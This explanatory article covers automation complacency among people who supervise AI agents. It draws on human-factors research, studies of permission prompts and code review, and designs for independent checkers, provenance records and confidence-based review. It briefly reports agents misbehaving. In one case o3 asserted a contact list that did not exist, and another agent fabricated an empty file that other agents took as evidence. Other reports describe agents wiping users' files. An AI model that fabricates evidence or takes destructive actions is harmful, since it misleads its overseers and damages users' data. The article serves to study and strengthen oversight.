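# Structural defences against automation complacency in AI agent pipelines: independent checks, provenance and confidence-based review

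## What is automation complacency, and what makes a defence against it structural?

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate and the stakes call for. It usually follows a run of good performance. The supervisor finds nothing wrong, so the checks become shorter and rarer, and eventually a failure gets through. The term comes from aviation, and much of the older research concerns cockpits and control rooms. People who supervise AI agents now face the same problem. An agent is a program built around a language model that plans a step towards a task, acts through tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, observes the outcome and repeats.

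Telling supervisors to concentrate harder has a poor record of reducing complacency. Three other defences depend much less on concentration: checks by something other than the agent that did the work, records that link each claim to its evidence, and confidence estimates used to select which cases a person reviews.

### Complacency, bias and the vigilance decrement

Checking less is often sensible. A pharmacist who supervises a new dispensing robot might open every tenth box in the first month, find no mistakes, and drop to one box in fifty. Checking less becomes complacency once the checks fall below what the robot's actual error rate and the danger of a wrong drug would justify. The pharmacist can't easily tell when this has happened, because opening fewer boxes also means finding fewer errors, which looks like further evidence that the robot is reliable.

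Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. For example, a pilot might shut down an engine in response to an automated alert even though the panel shows normal readings for that engine.

The vigilance decrement is the tendency for people to detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch for them. A guard watching security screens may notice a figure at the fence ten minutes into a shift but miss one at fifty minutes. This can happen even to someone who doesn't trust the equipment at all.

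Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish complacency from automation bias by how automation first fails after a long period of working correctly. Wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice reveals complacency, because only someone still looking independently would notice that it was missing. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, instead treats the two as overlapping effects that both centre on attention. It places complacency mainly where other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, which is the case in most office work.

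### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how people end up in this position. Bainbridge looked at chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

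People are bad at this monitoring. Citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Watching for unlikely abnormalities is therefore a job for an automatic alarm, but someone must then notice if the alarm stops working. Plants traditionally tried to enforce attention by making operators log the readings, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that the plant installs a controller because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, then asks a person to confirm that those decisions are right. The operator cannot redo them in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

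Taking over goes badly for a different reason, which is that the operator has not been controlling the process. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the process fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant's state; Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build one. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than average. The first generation of monitors could draw on skills from their years of manual work, but she doubted that their successors would have such skills. The same worry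 now extends to clinicians who work alongside AI. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on other people's experiments, and the half-hour figure should be applied with care. It describes a person watching a display on which almost nothing changes, but someone reviewing an agent's report has something to read in every item. The paper's division of labour, in which the machine does the routine work and the person monitors it and handles emergencies, is more likely to apply to agent pipelines.

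### Why agent pipelines are harder to supervise

An agent pipeline is a chain of AI agents and tools in which each step uses the output of earlier steps. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a working example. A lead agent writes a brief for a coding agent, analyst agents work on the data, and a reviewer agent either reports a result to the human or sends it back to the analysts for rework. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, learned from talks with industry that firms still rarely connect agents by design. The main exception is coding tools that start several worker agents.

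Unlike Bainbridge's operator, who suffered from too little happening, the supervisor of an agent pipeline has too much to follow, because agents act faster and in greater numbers than a person can keep up with. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for the result, in which repeated requests for approval wear down scrutiny until review becomes a reflex. Reviewers may not notice this happening. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), people supervising a coding agent were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

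Much of the work also goes unobserved. Planning and intermediate results sit in the separate contexts of several agents, so no single log contains the whole path to a decision. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that the system compresses many steps into a short, finished result for the user. That summary can hide the step that mattered.

Later steps in a pipeline can also reinforce an early mistake. In mid-2025 several agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from different companies share files and a group chat. One of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. Another agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Reid and colleagues report that four agents spent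 four days searching for the list while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. The same study cites an experiment by Barrak on a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that experiment, a flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

*meta-pipe* (2026), which presents a pipeline for systematic reviews of medical and scientific studies, gives the usual calculation of how errors build up along a chain. If each stage is 95% accurate and errors are independent, only about 60% of end results are right. (The figure fits a chain of ten stages, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.) The paper adds that this substantially overstates the problem. People correct some errors at decision points, some errors do not compound because a misclassified study drops out, and the stages that run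 ordinary statistical code add no language-model errors. These objections are fair, but assuming independence can also understate the problem when one error becomes the evidence for the next, as with the contact list.

### An invented example: 1,000 claims a day

Suppose a research pipeline has three agents. An extractor pulls findings from papers, an analyst combines them, and a writer turns the results into prose. Together they produce 1,000 factual claims a day, of which 50 are wrong, and one human reviewer checks their output before it reaches readers. These numbers are invented for illustration.

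One of the 50 might begin when the extractor reads a fall of 12% in a table and records it as 21%. The analyst correctly averages that figure with four others. The writer puts the average into a clear sentence with a citation. The reviewer sees only that sentence, and nothing in it looks wrong.

A reviewer with 1,000 claims to check in an eight-hour day has 29 seconds for each, which is enough to read it and perhaps feel that it sounds right. A proper check means opening the source, finding the passage and comparing the two. If that takes five minutes, the reviewer can check about 100 claims a day. This is the reviewer's review capacity, the number of cases a person can examine before the catch rate falls. The catch rate is the share of real errors that a checker or reviewer stops. If 50 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, a reviewer who stops 40 of them has a catch rate of 80%. The false alarm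 rate is the share of correct items that a checker or reviewer wrongly stops, so a reviewer who holds back 19 of the 950 correct claims has a false alarm rate of 2%.

If the reviewer picks 100 claims at random and checks them perfectly, they will catch about five of the wrong ones, and the other 45 or so will go out. Checking this way also encourages complacency, because there is a better than one-in-three chance that the first 20 checks of the day will find no errors.

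The problem is worse in a real pipeline than in the example, for two reasons. The count covers only claims that the pipeline makes, so it misses any study that the extractor skipped. And in a real pipeline, nobody knows the number 50. One way to estimate the catch rate without it is to use seeded faults, which are known errors placed in the stream of work to see whether reviewers or checkers catch them. Bainbridge thought that a similar method, artificially raising the rate of computer failure to keep operators alert, would teach them to distrust the system.

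### What "structural" means

A defence is structural if it operates whether or not a person is paying attention. The simplest test is to imagine the reviewer asleep. A banner reading "AI can make mistakes, review carefully" would have no effect, but a program that compares every extracted number with the source table would still run and stop the 21%.

Warnings, training courses and careful-review notices all depend on the reviewer's attention, which is what complacency weakens. The evidence that they work is weak. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, experts and beginners both show complacency, simple practice does not overcome it, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias in individuals or teams. That summary of many experiments may be too sweeping, since some pilot training programmes have reduced particular kinds of error. Training is still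 worth having for other reasons, such as preserving the takeover skills that Bainbridge worried operators would lose, but it is a poor safeguard late in a long, monotonous review.

Mandatory human approval is only partly structural. It creates a checkpoint, a fixed point in the pipeline that work cannot pass until a check has run, but the check itself still depends on the reviewer's judgment. A tired reviewer can click "approve" without thinking, just as Bainbridge's operators filled in their logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a record holding only accept or reject cannot distinguish a real review from a rubber stamp. *meta-pipe* describes the five compulsory human gates in its pipeline as a way of building trust, and leaves open whether human oversight makes the overall result more or less accurate.

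Shi and DiFranzo argue that when people stop watching each step, verification moves into the software around the agent. They examined 63 public papers, manuals and governance documents on agent systems to see how visible that verification was. Records of what agents did were clearly visible in 37 documents, the placement of checkpoints in 6, and the independence of whatever validates the work in 4. An outsider can therefore learn what an agent did more easily than how its work is checked. Shi and DiFranzo chose their sample for its rich detail and counted only what the documents disclose, so builders may well have controls that they don't describe.

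### Three defences

**Independent checks** address volume and speed, and they can stop an early error before later steps build on it. The checker can be a program, a model or a person. Software can check all 1,000 claims every day without becoming less thorough. A check's value depends on its independence, meaning how unrelated its misses are to the producer's errors and to other checkers' misses. If a second model reads 12% as 21% for the same reason as the extractor, it adds only delay. For high-consequence actions, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, recommends checking against measurements that the agent does not control, because an agent can reason soundly from a mistaken picture of the world.

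A **provenance** chain is a linked record of the sources, steps and agents behind a claim or action, and it lets a reviewer see steps that would otherwise be hidden. In the example, it would lead from the writer's sentence to the analyst's average, then to the five extracted figures, and from the figure of 21% to a cell in a table. The reviewer could then spend the five minutes comparing the figure with its source instead of searching for the source. Once somebody finds the error, the same links show which other claims used it. Each entry can also carry a verification status, which records whether a claim has been checked, by what and with what result. The empty file in the AI Village had neither provenance nor a verification status, so it looked like any other file. The astrophysics pipeline requires every agent's output to name the earlier outputs it is based on. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous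 Science* lists provenance among the mechanisms that autonomous workflows do not yet include as standard.

**Confidence-based review** addresses the shortage of human attention by using a confidence score for routing, which means deciding which cases proceed automatically and which go to a person. The score needs both calibration and discrimination, which are easy to confuse. A score is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the observed frequency, so that about 90% of claims given 90% are right. It discriminates if it ranks wrong outputs below right ones. A score that gave every claim in the example 95% would be perfectly calibrated, since 950 of the 1,000 are right, but useless for choosing which to review. With perfect discrimination, the 100 claims the reviewer has time to check would include all 50 wrong ones, whereas with no discrimination they would include only about five.

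Routing also changes the reviewer's job in a way Bainbridge would recognise. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software agents, argues that human judgment is becoming the scarce resource and that agents should take over routine triage and preliminary review. It also warns that people who receive only the rare and difficult cases lose the routine practice they need to handle them.

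## How much scrutiny do people lose when they supervise agents?

The case for the three defences depends on how much scrutiny people lose. Laboratory experiments give the clearest measurements, but they mostly involve dials and gauges. Studies of AI agents are more relevant but harder to interpret, because unless researchers planted the errors, nobody knows how many there were to find.

### Watching for rare signals

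During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers looking for German submarines missed more signals the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer step round a blank dial for up to two hours and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 National Academies chapter, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. Many later experiments confirmed the decline, which is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

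A watcher can miss a signal by not seeing it, or by seeing something and deciding not to report it. Signal detection theory separates these by counting false alarms as well as catches. Its measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the catch rate, F is the false alarm rate and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose a watcher begins a shift catching 80% of signals with 10% false alarms, and ends it catching 60% with 3% false alarms. The catch rate has dropped by 20 percentage points, but d′ is about 2.1 both times. The watcher can tell signals from background as well as before, but has become more reluctant to report one.

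*Vigilance and Target Detection* explains that many experiments on the vigilance decrement show this pattern, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. Sensitivity itself falls mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, rapid events or a heavy memory load. The same could easily happen to a reviewer of agent output. After a morning without errors, the reviewer may accept an odd-looking figure at noon that they would have checked against the source at nine o'clock.

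Detection also gets worse when background events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same, so people who answer a rapid stream of routine prompts may miss more. The findings on complicated work are more mixed. In some experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. This is another reason to be cautious about applying Bainbridge's half-hour figure to people who read reports.

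### When the automation works steadily

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied people who, unlike Mackworth's watchers, had a machine to rely on. Participants flew a simple flight simulation with several simultaneous tasks, one of which a computer handled for them.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment with 24 adults. Each participant used a joystick to keep a target centred and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Every ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The routine caught 14 in every block for some participants and 9 in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. Participants had to spot each fault the routine missed and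 press a key within ten seconds, before the fault cleared itself. The experimenters told all participants that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

In the first block, the steady and alternating conditions did not differ significantly. In each of the next eleven blocks, people whose routine alternated caught significantly more of the faults that it missed. Their catch rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with a steady routine stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the routine off. People who had worked with a steady routine then improved but still did not match the others.

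Among people with a steady routine, it made no significant difference whether the routine caught 14 faults or only 9, which the researchers had not expected. People whose computer missed almost half of the faults were apparently about as inattentive as people whose computer missed an eighth. The routine's consistency seems to have mattered more than how many faults it caught, but with 24 people spread over these conditions, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest difference.

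The 1993 paper, which covers two experiments and 40 participants, found complacency only when other tasks competed for attention, and it took about 20 minutes to show. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether reliability was steady or varied. A developer who approves an agent's commands while thinking about something else is in much the same position as the participants with three tasks.

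These experiments have a weakness as a guide to modern systems, since even the better routine missed one fault in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would still cause harm if the automation worked 99% of the time and then failed completely. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Training, instructions and a second person

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka worked with colleagues to test whether professional pilots, or two people instead of one, would resist the effect. In an experiment published in 2000, students worked on a simulated flight either alone or in pairs. The pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation had failed to flag, and to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing what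 the automation had missed.

A 2001 follow-up tested professional aircrews in a simulated cockpit. Two-person crews showed the bias just as single pilots had, and neither specific training nor on-screen reminders to verify the automation's information had a measurable effect. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey based their negative conclusion about training partly on this work.

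The student result is the more hopeful of the two, but training did not help people notice unflagged errors, which is where agent reviewers need help. A reviewer gets no alert when a clean sentence contains a wrong figure.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

The largest direct test of people supervising an agent comes from Anthropic and uses Claude Code, the coding agent it sells. In manual mode, Claude Code shows the user a permission prompt before it takes actions such as running a shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people who answer these prompts with a classifier, a model that screens each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

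Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

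Anthropic also compared the two command by command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both a person and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only 6 more than the classifier stopped alone. If people's misses were independent of the classifier's, people would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, but they blocked 6. The numbers are small, but people seem to have done worst on the commands that the classifier also missed.

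Testers also blocked the dangerous command less often later in a session. Those who saw it early blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been faster clickers from the start.

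The low level of scrutiny at the start is at least as striking as the later decline. Even early in a session, people approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Habit formed during the session can't explain that, although testers may have brought the habit from their ordinary work.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to real projects. Anthropic designed the comparison and published it in the announcement that made the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had nothing to lose if a disk was wiped, so they were probably less careful than they would be with their own files. However, they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate from the experiment for either the testers or the classifier, and a checker that blocked every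 command would have scored 100%. These problems are unlikely to reverse a gap as wide as the one between 143 and 937, but the gap in daily use could be quite different.

Anthropic also reports that in ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts. It's hard to judge how carefully they review from this rate alone, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic contrasts this rate with users' responses to the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, 39% of which they reject. The same people evidently do read some of what they have to approve. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because someone may reject a sound plan just to take a different approach, whereas few people have preferences about a command that lists files.

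Many users have set up their tools to show fewer permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad, such as allowing anything that runs through Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If these users still check the actions they exempted from prompts, they do it some other way.

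### Seven months of code review

Reviewing code takes more thought than answering a permission prompt. On the code-sharing site GitHub, contributors submit changes as pull requests, and reviewers can approve them, comment or ask for changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 400 reviewers as they handled more and more pull requests from AI agents. Each had reviewed at least ten, and together they completed 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025.

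When each reviewer's reviews are put in chronological order and divided into ten equal parts, approval rises from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, and requests for changes fall by half, from 11.2% to 5.6%. A simpler comparison of the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's reviews shows a smaller rise in approval, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change.

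Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Those whose approval rate rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments (rank correlation −0.56). The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think this reflects a longer queue, since the figure includes the time before a reviewer first looked at the request.

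Between January and June, reviewers' approval rate for agents' pull requests in these projects rose about 10 percentage points from 30.7%. Their approval rate for people's pull requests fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, so they had not simply become more lenient with everybody. The size of the pull requests hardly changed, so smaller, easier changes don't explain the rise either.

Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation is the most likely cause, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents more would have kept inspecting just as closely. The inference from fewer comments to habituation is weak, because better code would produce the same correlation. A reviewer who reads good code carefully has less to comment on and more reason to approve it. Better code from agents would also explain why approval rose for agents and not for people.

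The paper acknowledges that it has no direct measure of code quality over time, which is its central gap, and that developers updated the agents during 2025. In a statistical model meant to separate a reviewer's experience from the passing of time, experience mattered more. But the two rise together for any one reviewer, which makes them hard to separate. The result is also much firmer for some agents than others. Only reviewers of GitHub's Copilot showed a rise that was clearly different from zero, at 9.1 percentage points. The study establishes that reviewers approved more and wrote less, but not that they let more defects through.

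### When checking less is reasonable

If the agents' code was improving, approving more of it was the right response. The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a general version of this objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), arguing that experimenters had inferred complacency from missed failures without working out how often an ideal monitor would have looked. Even an ideal monitor will miss some failures, because a person with several instruments to watch can't look at all of them at once.

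A simple calculation shows when the objection applies. Let p be the chance that an item is wrong, L the time lost if the error goes undetected, and k the time a check takes. If checks always find errors, checking is worthwhile when pL > k. In the earlier example, properly checking one claim took five minutes. If an error that reaches readers takes ten hours to fix, checking is worthwhile when more than about 0.8% of claims are wrong (5 ÷ 600 ≈ 0.008). With 5% of claims wrong, a five-minute check saves an average of 30 minutes of later work. If the pipeline improved until only 0.5% were wrong, the average saving would fall to three minutes. A sensible reviewer would then stop checking routine claims and miss every remaining error without being complacent.

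This is a serious objection to any study that counts only misses. It also partly applies to the gauge experiments, because the experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel as well as to supervise the automatic routine. Someone who neglected the gauges was partly following instructions. But everyone received the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain why people with a steady routine did so much worse than people with an alternating one. An ideal monitor would also have looked more often at a routine that missed 7 faults per block than at one that missed 2, and there was no sign that people did.

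The testers in Anthropic's experiment lost nothing by approving everything, so by the formula it was reasonable for them not to read what they approved. For a developer with a production database, the potential loss L is enormous and the checking time k is a few seconds, so even a very small probability of harm p justifies reading the command. The formula also assumes that the reviewer knows p. A reviewer who now checks very little has only an old estimate of it, and the agent may have changed since.

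### Prompts that people can't judge

Low catch rates may also reflect prompts that give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of AI agents misusing file access, from February 2024 to March 2026. Some reports described losses, including wiped drives and unrecoverable personal documents, and others described weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. The researchers labelled a sample by hand, had an agent label the full set and then reviewed its labels.

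User review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, users had let actions go through automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed. Some cases involved both. A prompt normally shows the text of a command, but the user may be unable to work out from it how the command will affect their files. In one example from the paper, the agent asks the user to approve a long line of shell code that replaces a single word in a file. Short commands can be just as opaque. A request to run a script called `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

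Zhong and colleagues' figures don't measure how often approval prompts fail, because public reports overrepresent disasters and the researchers could not count the sessions in which approval worked well. The figures do show that paying attention would not always have been enough, since a careful user who approves `setup.py` without opening it makes the same mistake as a careless one.

This may partly explain the low starting level in Anthropic's experiment, although Anthropic describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous. It does not easily explain the fall, because a command is no harder to read after 50 prompts than after five.

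### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

The number of approvals may be a poor measure of scrutiny if experienced users supervise in some other way. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

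Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The idea is reasonable, and someone watching the overall direction of the work may well catch problems they would miss when reviewing one command at a time.

Interruptions are a loose measure of vigilance, however. When Anthropic classified the reasons for them, it found that users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default settings push new users towards approving each step, so part of the change may come from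 people adjusting the product to suit them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the same findings under the heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The sample probably also makes experienced users look better than they are. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily are likely to be unusually skilled with it, and users who had bad experiences had time to leave.

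Software also suits this style of supervision better than most other work, because people can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower or take another form in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Even in software, Dissanayake and colleagues found that supervisors missed defects that caused no visible failure. Users can interrupt an agent when it hangs or edits the wrong file, but they have no reason to step in if it copies 12% as 21% and carries on.

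## What does an independent checkpoint check, and how well does it work?

In the invented research pipeline, a checkpoint between the extractor and the analyst could stop the 21% figure even if no person noticed it. The checker would look up the cited table, find 12% and send the claim back before the analyst averaged it with anything else. Whether this works in practice depends on design details that are easy to get wrong.

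### From trigger to verdict

The simplest approach is to run the check every time one step passes work to the next. Running it only after an error message or a crash could save time, but would probably miss many failures. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a suite of tests for multi-agent systems, reports that about 75% of the failures it recorded were silent, meaning that the system gave a plausible-looking but unusable answer and no error message.

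What the checker can find then depends on the evidence it receives. If it receives only the claim that symptoms fell by 21%, it can judge only that the figure is plausible. If it also receives the extractor's notes, it can confirm that they agree with the claim, but the extractor wrote both, so they may share the same error. The checker needs the source table to find the 12% figure.

The test is the rule the checker uses to reach a verdict from this comparison. If the test is vague, such as whether the claim is well supported, the checker has to invent a standard each time. An example of a specific test is whether the figure appears in the cited table, in the row for the treated group and the column for the right date.

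A checker can pass the work, return it to the step that produced it, or escalate it to a person. Returned work should come with a reason, so that the extractor knows what to fix. The number of attempts also needs a limit, or two agents can pass the same claim back and forth indefinitely. *PhenoIntel* (2026) describes a web application for measuring plants from images, with a rule-based check at every stage boundary. When a check fails, the system can retry with a lower confidence threshold, switch to a more general model, or make a new plan, which it may do once per session. As a last resort, it reports a partial result and explains what failed. Lowering the threshold is questionable because it may produce a result only by accepting weaker evidence.

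Checkers also fail, for example when a source file is missing or a model times out. The pipeline should record such a check as unresolved and hold the work, because software that looks only for reported errors will otherwise count a check that never ran as a pass. The checkpoint in *PhenoIntel* guards against a similar mistake by treating empty output from the image analysis as an error, even if the analysis reports success. *VReAct* (2026), a design for building verification into agents, adds that a pipeline should report a failed step instead of quietly replacing it with an easier one. For instance, an extractor that can't find a study's 12-month result should not substitute the 6-month result.

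### Why check between steps?

When the extractor hands over its findings, the wrong figure is a single number with a single source. After the next handoff, it is part of an average, so a checker has to open five papers and repeat the calculation. By the time the writer has finished, the average may appear in a summary, a table and a recommendation. Fixing the error then also takes more work, because the analyst and the writer have to redo their parts.

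Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how much harder errors become to find as they pass through a pipeline of agents. A researcher agent takes figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a report, and a reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. They altered 346 figures in the researcher's output, changing amounts of money by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points, and looked for the errors after each agent's step. OpenAI's GPT-4o, working without the filings, detected 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report. A program that had the correct values detected 91.9% and 67.1%. Both detection rates fell most when the analyst turned raw figures into calculated ones.

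In a further experiment, the same kind of program checked the work either after every handoff or only at the end. Without checks, 60.7% of the planted errors survived into the final report. A check at the end reduced this to 58.4%, and checks after every handoff reduced it to 16.2%. The share of reports with no planted errors rose from 18.6% without checks to 68.6% with checks after every handoff.

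Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens. The experiment can't support that, because the final check could only detect errors and no later agent corrected them, so the survival rate could hardly have fallen. A real final check would send the report back for correction. Since the program in the earlier experiment found two-thirds of the errors in finished reports, such a check would probably do much better than 58.4%, though the work would have to be redone.

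The paper also reports that the last of the three checks between agents caught just 10.7% of errors, and concludes that errors in finished prose are almost impossible to recover. But the 10.7% appears to be a share of all 346 errors, and only 85 of those were still in the text at the last check. If so, that check caught around 37 of the 85, or about 44%, which is modest but too high to support the paper's conclusion.

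The checks between agents already had the correct figures, which most real checks would not. Even so, in 87 of 266 interventions, the check removed a wrong value but the next agent did not replace it with the right one, leaving a gap in the report. This is an argument for returning work to the agent that made the error, or at least for supplying the correct value directly, instead of passing a note to the next agent.

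However, checks between steps can't replace a final one. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical model of where to focus checking effort, separates the errors a step inherits from those it makes. A check on a step's input removes only inherited errors, so even a perfect check leaves the errors that step then makes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that failures can also arise from how components interact, even when each works as designed. Suppose the extractor correctly copies five figures and the analyst correctly averages them, but three of the studies covered adults and two covered children. Each step would pass its own check, but the average might still be useless to a reader who asked about adults.

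### Four kinds of checker

The type of checker determines which errors a checkpoint can find:

| Checker | What it compares the work with | Errors it can find | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic test | A fixed rule or the source text | Wrong formats, sums that don't add up, figures absent from the source | A genuine figure used with the wrong meaning |
| Re-derivation | A second result worked out from the original evidence | Misreadings, faulty calculations, skipped items | Errors in the evidence, or ones that both attempts make |
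| Second model with a rubric | Written criteria and, ideally, the source | Contradictions, unsupported conclusions, implausible figures | Plausible errors, especially without the source |
| Person | The purpose of the work and knowledge of the field | Work that answers the wrong question, unusual circumstances | Small errors in a large volume of good work |

**Deterministic tests** are programs that always give the same answer for the same input. The most basic test checks data against a schema, which specifies the form the data must take, such as a percentage between 0 and 100. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) explains how a program can also check a value against its source document. The program searches the document for the exact value, allowing for small differences in formatting, and looks for it near an expected label such as "Total:". It then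 tests whether related values are consistent, such as whether the lines of an invoice add up to its total. It combines the results into a score and sends the document to a person if the score is too low. The paper comes from a company that sells such a system, and its performance figures are illustrative, so they don't show how well the method works.

In the running example, searching the paper for 21% would catch the error if that number appeared nowhere in it. If 21% were the result for another group of patients, the search would find the number and miss the error unless the program also checked the row label. Matching numbers would not catch a writer's claim that a treatment caused a fall when the study had only observed one.

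**Re-derivation** means doing the work again from the original evidence and comparing the results. A second extractor would receive the paper and the question but not the first extractor's answer, which might influence its reading. If it also compiled its own list of findings, the comparison would show which ones the first extractor had skipped. Most other checks can't do this because they start from the claims the pipeline made. But re-derivation can take as much work as the original task, and a mismatch shows that at least one extractor is wrong without showing which.

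**A second model** can check things that are hard to write a program for, such as whether a conclusion follows from the data. It applies a rubric, a written list of criteria. *SAFE* (2026) uses a separate model to check each step of an argument against the supplied evidence and return feedback when a step is invalid.

A second model that can't see the source documents mostly finds errors that look odd. Singh and Pawar asked several models to spot altered figures in the researcher's output without showing them the filings. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 98% of the altered percentages but only 70% of the altered dollar amounts. A change of several points can make a percentage look absurd, but a large company's costs are still believable when they are 13% too high. The best model caught 87% of all the errors. These rates don't measure false alarms.

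**A person** can notice that a technically correct report answers a question nobody asked, or that a hospital changed its record system halfway through a study. But people are slow and their scrutiny is unreliable, so it makes sense to use them where the other checkers can't decide. *VReAct* applies the same reasoning to programs and models, using a model only for questions that programs can't settle. Its pilot system runs eleven quick program tests on an agent's plan to find problems such as duplicate steps or tools that don't exist. A model then judges whether the plan would answer the question if every step succeeded.

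### How Claude Code's auto mode works

The classifier that caught 89% of dangerous commands in the experiment with human testers is part of Claude Code's auto mode, a checkpoint for actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its design and earlier tests.

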